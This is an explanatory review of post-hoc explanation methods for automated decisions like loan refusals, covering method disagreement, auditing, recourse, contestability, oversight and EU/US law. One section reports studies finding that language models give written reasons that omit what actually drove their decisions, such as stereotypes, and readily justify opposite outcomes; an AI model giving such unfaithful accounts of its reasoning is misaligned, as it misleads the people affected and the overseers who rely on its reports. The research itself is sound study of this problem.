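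*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising when a linear summary fails to describe a highly non-linear model. It proves a similar failure for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead of individual features. Group scores are attractive for the invented model, where the attributions of the missed payment and the debt ratio match the effect of a change only as a pair. A single score for the pair removes the need to decide how to split the extra penalty between them.

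### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether bankruptcy pushed towards refusal or away from it. Nearly everyone thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

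Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both, and the remaining two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features. When SHAP is run on the invented applicant with two different baselines, the top two features are the debt ratio and the missed payment in one run and the missed payment and income in the other, so feature agreement is one half.

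The main experiment compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data on reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, so one method's ranking tended to reverse the other's. The methods agreed somewhat more on which features belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 features. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

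Some methods did agree. Integrated gradients consistently matched a simpler method that multiplies each feature's value by its slope. On images divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. When one of the explanations came from Kernel SHAP, they chose it about two thirds of the time.

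*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This would spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Do they disagree because they answer different questions?

A defender of these methods can argue that they measure different things. The earlier figures of −15, 20 and zero for the invented applicant's missed payment are all correct answers to different questions, and a developer who knows which question matters can choose the right method. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured, since a slope and a comparison with a distant baseline need not rank features in the same order.

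Two explanations of a decision can disagree even when they address the same question. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit decision for which approximate SHAP names different important features when the software runs twice with different random seeds. At least one of those explanations is therefore inaccurate.

The reply also assumes that somebody has chosen which question to answer. An applicant who asks "why was I refused?" has not specified a baseline, and Regulation B lets US lenders choose among several comparisons. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) accept that the methods measure different aspects of a model, and argue that somebody therefore has to choose among them, usually the organisation whose decision is in dispute.

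### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context. They all want the most revealing explanation, and several different explanations can help them. A loan refusal creates an adversarial context because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender, so the lender has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge.

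Their argument is that nothing about a complex model determines which explanation is the right one, so the lender's preference can decide. They compare the problem to clustering, in which analysts sort data into groups without any correct grouping to check against. Simple tests can exclude methods that ignore the model, but many plausible ones remain. The lender chooses the method, its settings, the background data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation:

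- For one person in a census dataset, SHAP gave the first feature a large share, while a method based on DiCE counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.
- With a common type of black-box model, every applicant in the German credit data had more than 100 different counterfactuals.
- A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but SHAP explained a prediction they shared in different ways.
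- On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same type of model trained on random labels.

The last result is the most worrying for applicants because it suggests that an explanation can look normal even if the model has learned nothing.

A lender can benefit from this freedom without saying anything false, for instance by choosing a baseline that keeps the debt ratio out of the explanation. Researchers have also shown that explainers can deliberately manipulate explanations, but the argument does not depend on that.

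Bordt and colleagues add that people often come to trust a human expert by testing the expert's explanations over time. A refused applicant usually gets one letter and has no further dealings with the decision-maker, so they can't test its explanations this way. Martens and colleagues, some of whom helped develop counterfactual methods, warn that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability".

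The argument is strongest when the lender can choose its settings after seeing the results. A regulator could weaken the argument by fixing the method, the baseline and the distance measure in advance, although the lender could still choose among equally accurate models. The parties' interests also partly overlap, since a lender that hopes to win the applicant back next year gains by saying what to improve. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society is unwilling to give the users of black-box models any such discretion, it has to forbid those models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

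### How much access an auditor needs

Applicants who cannot rely on the lender could pool their letters and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many cases this would take if the auditor sees only files, decisions and explanations. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule for a region around the person, such as "among people like you, the lender refuses those with a debt ratio above 40". An auditor can test such a rule only on people inside that region.

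The number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the population that any of these regions covers. With too few cases, every auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of misjudging some combination of model and explanations. With enough cases, a simple procedure works. The auditor splits the cases into two parts and uses one to check the explanations in the other. If every region covers at least 1% of applicants, 5,000 letters should include about 50 or more people from each, which is manageable for a consumer group.

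But λ can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three nested spheres, where points on the middle sphere get a different decision from points on the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, a linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is about one person in 1.2 billion.

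Credit data isn't arranged in nested spheres, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable for tables with few features. Their statement that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations" is therefore too strong for short rules about a few facts, though it seems right for complex models with many features. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP value doesn't define a region or rule that an auditor could test. Even a successful audit shows only that the explanations match the decisions, and the explanations could still mislead in other ways.

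Yadav (2022) reaches a more hopeful result in *XAudit* by giving the auditor more power. This auditor chooses which files to submit to a hidden model and receives a decision and an explanation for each. If the model is linear, counterfactual explanations help a great deal, which fits the finding by Otto and colleagues that a single exact counterfactual can reveal a whole linear rule. Anchors can be much less helpful in the worst case, but typical ones still reduced the number of queries significantly. The two results are compatible because Yadav's auditor mainly uses explanations to learn about the model, whereas Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's must check whether the explanations are true.

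An explanation is much easier to check with access to the model. An auditor who can submit files can verify a counterfactual with one run, provided that the system they query is the one that made the decision. Verifying "missed payment: −15" takes eight runs, and the auditor also needs the baseline. An authority or a court could get this access through the confidential procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, if it asks for the model and the settings as well as the explanation.

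In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) doubt that explanations can ever certify fair reasoning. They call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of showing that a model applies the same criteria to every group, because the answer depends on what would happen if a person belonged to another group, and past data cannot show this without assumptions about causes. An auditor with access to the model can test part of this by changing the sex recorded in a person's file and rerunning the model. But if the person had been of another sex, their income and work history might also have been different, and access to the model does not show how.

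### Reasons that a language model writes for its own decisions

A language model can assess an application and write out its reasons in plain English, so nobody has to choose a baseline or a distance measure. But those reasons are also model output, and nothing in how the model produces them ensures that they describe how it reached the decision. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that they often do not. Turpin and colleagues found that models frequently gave answers based on stereotypes and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype. Lanham and colleagues found that models' use of their written reasoning when answering varies by task and often declines in larger models.

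Veldanda's own study tested whether models explain the same decision equally well to everyone. It used 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, each in two versions that differed only in demographic cues such as the person's name. The prompt stated the decision and asked five language models to explain it. On average, the two explanations differed by 30 words in length and two US school grades in reading level. The differences in length were 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally carefully to everyone, did not significantly reduce the differences in style.

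The main statistical test is weak because it only shows that the size of the differences is above zero. Two explanations would nearly always differ somewhat in length, even if both names came from the same group. The study shows that changing a name can change the explanation, but it is weaker evidence that particular groups systematically get worse explanations.

For comparison, Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario. The models did so for 396 of the 400 pairs, and the other four failed because of technical errors. The models had been told to justify decisions they had not made, so this does not show that they misreport the reasons for their own decisions. But if a model can readily write reasons for both approving and refusing the same applicant, a plausible explanation is very weak evidence of what determined its decision.

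A lender can test the model's written reason for a decision. If the written reason for refusing a loan is a missed payment, the lender can remove the missed payment from the prompt and run the model many times, much as Goethals and colleagues do with their prompt counterfactuals. If the model still refuses the loan just as often, the missed payment alone did not cause the refusals, and the lender should not give it as the sole reason.

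## Whether explanations let people change, contest or override a decision

An explanation can support recourse, contestation and human oversight. In recourse, a person accepts the decision as correct and takes steps to get a better one later. In contestation, the person challenges the decision as wrong. In human oversight, a reviewer, such as a senior loan officer, can override the model.

Changing, contesting and overriding a decision each require different information. If the hypothetical applicant did miss a payment, they cannot undo it, so they would have to change their income or debts to get a different decision. If the payment arrived on time and the lender recorded it wrongly, the applicant needs to know that the record exists and how much it affected the decision. To override the decision, a reviewer needs some reason to suspect that the model got this particular case wrong.

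### Reasons without recourse

US lenders often choose the reasons in a refusal letter by taking the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether such lists tell people how to get approved. For each refused person, they worked out which changes to each feature were possible (age cannot change at will, for example) and reran the model on the changed files. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of those changes that lead to approval:

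μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval ), where a is a random possible change to feature j

The hypothetical applicant's missed payment scores zero because it cannot change. If the debt ratio can fall to any whole number from 0 to 49, 17 of those 50 values would lead to approval, so it scores 34%. Income scores 58% if the analyst assumes it can rise to any whole number of thousands up to 100, but 19% if the assumed ceiling is 70. An analyst who sets the ceiling too high will make a pay rise look like an easier way to get approval than it is.

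One test used data from the credit-scoring company FICO on 5,842 people. A logistic regression refused 56.1% of them. Of those refused, 41.0% could have gained approval by changing one feature, and 36.8% only by changing several at once. The other 22.2% could not have gained approval through any possible change. In 77.3% of cases, none of SHAP's top four features could have brought approval on its own. For LIME, the figure was 92.7%.

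These figures somewhat understate how well the methods work. No list could have passed the test for the 59% of people who had no single change available, and a list also failed if it named two features that work together. Among the other 41%, SHAP named a useful feature for a little over half and LIME for fewer than a fifth. Leaving out features that nobody can change raised SHAP's overall success rate only from 22.7% to 29.7%.

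A list of features also omits the direction and size of the change needed for approval. On another dataset, a tree-based model would have approved one applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 only if that income fell by at least $581, but an applicant who saw only "income" in a letter would probably try to earn more.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing only features that could each bring approval if changed alone, and withholding the explanation if there are none. This is reasonable for advice on how to get approved, but a US lender owes reasons even to people who can't change the outcome. Those people may also have the best grounds for a complaint. In an illustration from the same paper, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings, and a 62-year-old applicant would want to know that age was the reason.

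### Changing the file without changing the outcome

A change that leads a model to make a more favourable prediction may not improve the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model favours people who have a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches skills that make applicants more qualified, whereas GitHub activity is mostly an effect of being qualified and can be faked with software.

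Three methods of choosing advice treat this difference differently:

- Counterfactual explanation: minimise c(x, x′) so that L̂(x′) = 1
- Causal recourse: minimise c(x, a) so that P( L̂(Xᵖ) = 1 | x, do(a) ) ≥ t
- Improvement-focused recourse: minimise c(x, a) so that P( Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a) ) ≥ t

Here c is the burden on the applicant, L̂ is the model's decision, and L is whether the person is actually qualified. do(a) means that the person takes action a, and the superscript p marks values after the action. A counterfactual explanation only has to describe an application that the model would approve. Causal recourse also accounts for how changing one feature affects others, but its goal is still the model's approval. Improvement-focused recourse requires actions that will probably make the person qualified.

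The last two need causal knowledge that the model does not contain. Causal recourse, for example, must account for how a pay rise lowers the debt ratio if repayments stay the same. It is harder to know whether a change makes repayment more likely. The invented applicant could pay off debts from savings, or replace them with a relative's loan that no credit bureau records. The formula awards the same points for both, so an explanation of the formula does not distinguish between them.

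### When the model changes before the applicant returns

Lenders retrain their models, and the new data may include people who followed advice based on the old model. If thousands of applicants fake their GitHub activity, it will no longer count as a sign of skill in a retrained model, and later applicants who follow the same advice will fail.

König and colleagues simulated whether people who act on a model's advice are still accepted after the model is retrained. They used five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data, and retrained each model on data of which a third came from people who had acted on its advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of those people fell by nearly 80% if the advice came from counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. If it came from improvement-focused recourse, the acceptance rate did not change in any setting. The simulations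 made effects of the predicted outcome easier to change than its causes, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse always recommended changing an effect. The results show how badly such advice can fail, but not how often real lenders would give it.

Advice to change a real cause can fail too. In another of their examples, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of them are qualified, compared with 45% of those without one. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are. The model accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, so it rejects only the unqualified people without a degree, and the advice they receive is to get one.

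The degree helps, but only 18% of the people who newly earn one become qualified through it, because most of them lack some other quality that the data do not record. If they supply 20 of every 100 files in the retraining data, and the original degree holders supply 40, then 60 files show a degree. Only about 26 of those 60 people are qualified. That is 43%, less than half, so the new model rejects everybody with a degree. König and colleagues prove that advice about causes stays valid under certain conditions, for instance if the unrecorded influences are drawn afresh each time, but a borrower's self-discipline or chronic illness probably carries over from one application to the next.

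Recommendations can also stop working while the model stays the same. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) added trends to three datasets, such as a drift in incomes, and tested whether the recommended changes still worked 50 time steps later. It compared six versions of existing methods that ignored time with a new method that forecast the trends and allowed for them.

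| Data | Methods that ignore time, at first | After 50 steps | Time-aware method, at first | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 78–92% | 7–39% | 82% | 72% |
| Census incomes | 54–99% | 54–97% | 98% | 96% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 65–100% | 43–87% | 100% | 78% |

The loan result is the most dramatic, but the trends were simulated and the census data hardly changed, so these percentages are not estimates for real banks. The 72% also had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points between runs. De Toni and colleagues say that banks have suitable records of people reapplying for loans but rarely make them public.

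The invented applicant could have the same problem. An income of 50 and a debt ratio of 40 give a score of exactly 40. If interest rates push the ratio to 42 while the applicant is working towards that income, the extra penalty applies again and the score is 29. Advice that requires more than the minimum gives some protection, but De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend can eventually make it too small. Recalculating the advice when the applicant returns does not solve the problem, because the new steps also take time.

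When places or funds are limited, an applicant's chance of getting a different decision also depends on the other applicants. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) warns that people who follow the recommendations they receive change the pool in which everyone competes. It presents an algorithm trained to give advice that should hold for a chosen period despite these changes.

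Wachter and colleagues suggested a simpler protection, in which the lender promises by contract to give the loan to anyone who reaches the target in time. The lender, instead of the applicant, then bears the risk that the model is retrained. The promise also gives the lender a reason to recommend changes that make people more likely to repay, because it will have to lend to them.

### What counts as a wrong decision

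Contestation starts from the opposite belief, that the applicant deserved the loan already. Saying what this means is harder than it sounds, because nobody knows on the day of a refusal whether the applicant would have repaid. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, therefore distinguish three decisions about the same person:

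- The normatively correct decision approves exactly the people who would repay: d* = y, where y is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.
- The epistemically correct decision approves if p(x) > τ. Here p(x) is the true share of people with features x who repay, and τ is the lender's chosen threshold.
- The actual decision approves if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here p̂ is the model's estimate, and x̃ is what the lender has on file, which may be wrong.

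They then define four levels at which something can be wrong. The examples below are added here and assume a threshold of 80%.

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match what the person would do | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what the person's true features support | 90% of such people repay, but the model estimates 70% and refuses |
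| Somewhere contestability | The decision would be wrong for some similar file | The refusal is right, but the model wrongly approves a near neighbour |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | An estimate is off for some similar file | The model estimates 85% for a neighbour instead of 95%, and approves either way |

Higher rows in the table give stronger grounds for reversal, but the top two don't always apply together. If a lender refuses ten people who each have a 70% chance of repaying, about seven of them would have repaid, so those refusals are normatively wrong even though the features support all ten. A lender with a strict threshold accepts many such refusals to avoid defaults.

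Under the definitions, a lender has to meet only its own standards. An applicant who thinks the threshold is too high, or the data reflect past discrimination, needs a different argument. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this and do not address those disputes.

### Why an odd explanation does not prove an error

People often judge an explanation by rules of thumb, such as that similar applicants should get the same decision, or that asking for a smaller loan should never hurt an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on the German credit data and found a refusal that breaks both rules. The applicant had asked for 1,344 marks, and the nearest counterfactual that changed only one feature was a request for 1,382 marks, which the tree would have approved.

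Something is clearly wrong with this tree, but the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal. A counterexample in the paper has this structure. Suppose the true chance of repaying is 20% for one person and 26% for another, the approval threshold is 50%, and the model doubles both figures. It refuses the first person at 40% and approves the second at 52%. If the first person complains that somebody very similar got a loan, the lender should correct the second person's approval.

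The paper proves similar limits for two other methods. If LIME fits the model well enough and gives a feature the wrong sign, the model's estimate must be wrong for some nearby case, though all its decisions nearby may still be right. If an anchor for a refusal overlaps enough with a rule that people consider sufficient for approval, the model's decision must be wrong for some nearby case, though not necessarily the applicant's. All three results assume that the human rule is correct, which it may not be.

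The mathematics is sound, but the German example would be harder for a lender to defend than the mathematics implies. An applicant can ask whether the lender stands by its approval at 1,382. If it does, and if it agrees that a smaller loan is no riskier, it has no basis for refusing 1,344. To keep the refusal, it must either disown the approval or argue that people who borrow less are riskier. Freiesleben and colleagues want to bind lenders to their own commitments, and the counterfactual does that fairly well here, though it cannot establish the true risk.

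### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally good models disagree about the same person. A training procedure involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and another choice can produce a model with the same accuracy but different decisions. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. If approval is right, 70 models are wrong. If refusal is right, 30 are. At least 30% are therefore wrong in either case:

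P( the decision is epistemically wrong ) ≥ min{ P(approve), P(refuse) }

The probability is taken over all the models the lender might have drawn, and it does not measure how likely this refusal is to be wrong. If refusal is right, the 30 models that approve are mistaken, and the lender's model is not one of them. The lender could even cite the 70 models that refuse as support for its decision. Agreement among models is also little proof that a decision is right, since 100 models trained on the same faulty data can all make the same mistake.

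Disagreement between equally good models is better evidence that a decision was arbitrary than that it was wrong. Someone whose loan depended on a random seed has a fair complaint even if nobody can say which answer was right. The lender could meet that complaint by letting all 100 models vote, but the applicant would still be refused. The argument also helps borderline applicants most. The invented applicant is 27 points short, so equally good models would probably all refuse the loan.

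Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report any disagreement among models in each person's case, and to draw those models at random without regard to that person's features. Otherwise a lender could keep training models until it had a set that agreed. The researchers concede that training and vetting many models would be costly.

### Wrong data, and facts the model never saw

An applicant has a more straightforward case when feature values are incorrect. Suppose the lender recorded the invented applicant's missed payment by mistake. An applicant who found only this error would get it corrected, but the score would rise only from 13 to 33 and the lender would still refuse the loan. If the true debt ratio is also 36 instead of 50, the corrected score is 20 + 38 − 18 = 40, and the lender should approve the loan.

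The partial correction still helps because it cuts the shortfall from 27 points to 7, so an income of 45 would now be enough. Under the definitions above, however, a refusal that stands after the correction is not epistemically contestable if 33 is the right score. A test based only on the final decision seems too narrow here, because other lenders may see the same record.

To find errors that matter, applicants need their own data and what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of changed files. They present this as going beyond standard explanations, but in practice it amounts to counterfactuals for which the applicant chooses the changes. That choice makes a large difference. A letter that mentions only an income of 65,000 euros does not reveal that the missed payment and debt ratio on file are wrong. An applicant who can enter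 "no missed payment, debt ratio 36" immediately sees that the model would approve the application.

The proof assumes that the model decides correctly when given the right data. This assumption is fair in a dispute, because a lender can hardly deny it without casting doubt on its other decisions. It is in tension with the argument from multiplicity, which assumes that the data are correct and that the model may be wrong. An applicant can still use both, as lawyers do when they argue in the alternative. The applicant also has to prove the true values, for example with bank statements.

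The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which is facts that the model did not use and that would change the decision. The invented applicant might show that the payment was late because of a fault at the bank, or produce a contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using more features never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if the lender knows the true probabilities.

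The theorem does not hold in general unless the threshold is 50%. For example, a lender with a threshold of 80% would approve all of 100 applicants who each have an 85% chance of repaying, and on average 15 would default. If new evidence then showed that 50 of them had a 95% chance of repaying and the other 50 had a 75% chance, the lender would refuse the second group. On average, 37.5 of those refused would have repaid, and 2.5 of those approved would default. The expected number of wrong decisions would therefore rise from 15 to 40.

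The lender is nevertheless better off by its own standard. A threshold of 80% makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower. If each good borrower turned away counts as 1 and each default as 4, the lender's total cost falls from 60 to 47.5. Considering all the evidence is therefore still justified by the lender's costs, but applicants as a group may receive fewer loans.

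The lender usually has no data on how a bank fault or a new contract affects repayment, so someone has to judge the effect. Applicants will also submit only the facts that help them, but the theorem assumes that the lender sees the same extra features for everyone. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate, and they accept that their framework works best when both want an accurate decision.

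### What explanations do for a reviewer

An employee of the organisation that made an automated decision usually judges any challenge to it. An explanation can show this reviewer which features affected the decision, but it is based on the same data as the decision. An entry such as "Missed payment: −15" looks the same whether the applicant missed the payment or the record is wrong. To catch a wrong record, the reviewer needs outside evidence, such as the applicant's bank statement.

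An explanation may help more with faults in the model if it leads reviewers to follow good outputs and reject bad ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether reviewers do this. If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, a reviewer who always agrees is also right in 90 but corrects nothing. A reviewer who overrides 8 wrong decisions and 4 right ones is right in 94.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in which 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Each person saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a point counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one set of changed values that would push the predicted price past a threshold, while an interval counterfactual gives ranges of such values.

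In the first part, participants saw a house's features, the AI's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The differences from that group, after adjustment for gender, education and age, were:

| Explanation | Coefficient (negative means smaller errors) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |
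| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Feature importance scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |

The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so Röber and colleagues go too far in saying that their results clearly show the superiority of intervals. In the second part, participants saw only the house and had to guess what the AI would predict. None of the explanations helped, so whatever people had gained in the first part, they had not learned to anticipate the model.

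In the third part, participants chose between letting the AI set the price and relying on their own estimate. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. In a logistic model, their odds of doing so were about 54 times as high as those of otherwise similar participants without explanations (coefficient 3.989). The size of this effect is hard to take literally, but its direction, toward relying on the AI, matters for oversight. The other two explanations had no significant effect, and the interval effect disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden.

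Deferring to the AI was generally sensible in this task, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But the results don't separately report the cases where the AI was badly wrong, so they can't show whether intervals helped people notice those cases or only made them more willing to follow the AI. Greater reliance on a model without a better ability to predict it is a concern for a bank that wants its staff to catch errors. House prices are also an easier subject than loan refusals, where a reviewer may never learn whether the refused person would have repaid.

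Röber and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which point counterfactuals improved people's performance and others in which they did not, although participants fairly consistently said they found them useful. Röber and colleagues also cite a study by Lucic and colleagues that used ranges of feature values to explain a model's large errors, which is closer to a reviewer's job. Its participants averaged about 81% on the tasks, but the study had no control group, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. According to a 2023 count, only 7% of papers that introduce a counterfactual method test it on users.

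### Uber's automatic deactivations

Some organisations have no reviewer who could use an explanation. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. It was the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

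The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while deactivated. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions and had violated Article 13 by telling drivers too little about them. The fine covers both violations, not just the lack of human review.

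France's data protection authority, CNIL, worked with its Dutch counterpart on the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says Article 22 applied because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in the decision-making process. This goes further than the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's 2023 finding that the role of staff in other deactivations was little more than symbolic.

Uber disputes the decision and has appealed. A spokesperson told Sterling that the company's policies include human reviews. The European Data Protection Board notes that Uber has stopped the violations and that no court has given a final ruling. A policy that provides for review today would not show whether anyone reviewed a particular driver's case in 2019. A court would need records of who looked at the case, when, and whether they could have decided differently.

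Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. An accurate explanation sent after a deactivation would not have met that objection, because the driver would already have been out of work.

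## The argument that post-hoc explanations satisfy the law

A lender that runs SHAP or DiCE on every refusal may conclude that it has met its legal duty to explain. The reasoning behind that conclusion has four premises:

1. The law asks for the logic of a decision or the main reasons for it.
2. A post-hoc method supplies that logic or those reasons accurately.
3. The person who receives the explanation can understand and use it.
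4. An authority can verify it.

If all four premises are true, a lender can keep a model that nobody can follow and still comply. The premises may not be true for every legal duty, so the argument could hold for a lender's US refusal notices but fail for its answers to requests under the GDPR.

### The best case for compliance

The argument is strongest under US law. Regulation B requires only the principal reasons for a decision, and its official commentary lets a lender choose them by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among all applicants. For a model that only adds up points, interventional SHAP makes exactly this comparison if the background data are all applicants. A lender that uses SHAP on a more complex model can therefore argue that it is extending a method the commentary already accepts.

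In the EU, defenders of post-hoc explanations can point to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. The Court of Justice suggested there that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, which is the information a counterfactual explanation gives.

Grozdanovski (2024) adds an argument from the right to a fair trial. EU liability rules for AI mainly help litigants find out whether a company followed the required standards. Grozdanovski argues that this is not enough for a fair resolution, because the parties also need to know how the system worked and why it made the harmful decision. Without post-hoc explanations, the person suing cannot argue on equal terms with the company. This is a good reason to want such explanations in court, but it does not show that existing methods are accurate enough.

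### Different laws need different explanations

The first premise treats the law as a single requirement. Fresz and colleagues examined several fields of European and German law and concluded that each requires explanations with different properties. A company director who relies on a model's recommendation has to check that it is plausible, because the director remains liable for the decision. A refused applicant needs grounds for questioning the refusal. Developers and operators are responsible for the safety of the whole system, so they need to know how the model behaves in general. Fresz and colleagues found that current methods do not fully meet these needs, especially in ensuring that explanations are correct and estimating how much confidence they deserve.

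Many duties under the AI Act do not concern explanations. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) studied a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, which helps hospital staff decide whom to move when the unit is full. Explanations can help the staff oversee such a system, but a provider of a high-risk system must also manage risks, check its data, keep logs and test for accuracy and security. Hummel and colleagues accept that explanation methods cannot meet all these obligations.

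Górski objects to the first premise even where a duty plainly concerns explanation. In Górski's view, technical explanations given to consumers are a "regulatory fiction", meaning that the company formally complies but the consumer gains nothing. Górski thinks that disclosing the source code, weights and training data as well would not be enough, because somebody would still have to connect them to the applicant's situation.

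Górski bases part of this argument on the wording of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. Similarly, under guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, the controller should explain which categories of data it uses, why they are pertinent, how it builds a profile and why that profile is relevant to the decision. SHAP can show that a missed payment lowered a score, but only the lender can explain why it considers a missed payment relevant to the loan.

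A lender could meet much of this objection by having staff add a few paragraphs to the SHAP output explaining why the lender uses each kind of data, what threshold it applies and what happens after the model produces a score. The letter would be better, but the SHAP output would then be only one part of the explanation, and running the software would not be enough to comply.

The courts have not gone as far as Górski wants. Górski cites a 2023 Amsterdam ruling that required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to factors across all cases. The later Dun & Bradstreet judgment goes further and requires disclosure of the principles actually applied to the person's own data, but it still does not require a justification of the decision.

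### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure how well ten post-hoc methods fit the AI Act. They first worked out which properties each article demands, then gave every method a score from 1 to 5 for each property. These are the scores for the three methods that lenders are most likely to consider:

| Property | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only features that influenced the output | 5 | 2 | 5 |
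| Leaves out no feature that influenced it | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Covers the model's full rationale | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Stability | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistance to manipulation | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Uses few features | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Level of detail | 3 | 2 | 3 |

For Article 86, the right of affected people to an explanation, the researchers count all of these except the third and the last. They divide each score by 5 and average the scores within three groups, which are faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Resistance to manipulation gets half weight because they read the article as requiring it only in part. The total is the average of the three groups:

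SHAP: (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

DiCE: (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.67

LIME: (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.40

SHAP ranks first for Article 86. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short rule, comes second with a total score of 0.68, and RuleSHAP and DiCE each score 0.67. SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11, with 0.76. LIME and DiCE are not eligible for Article 11 because they explain individual decisions, while the article requires a description of the whole system before anyone uses it.

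ChatGPT drafted the property scores. The three researchers then checked them against the literature and changed every one, so the final numbers are their own judgements. The draft may still have influenced those judgements, and another team might well have chosen different numbers.

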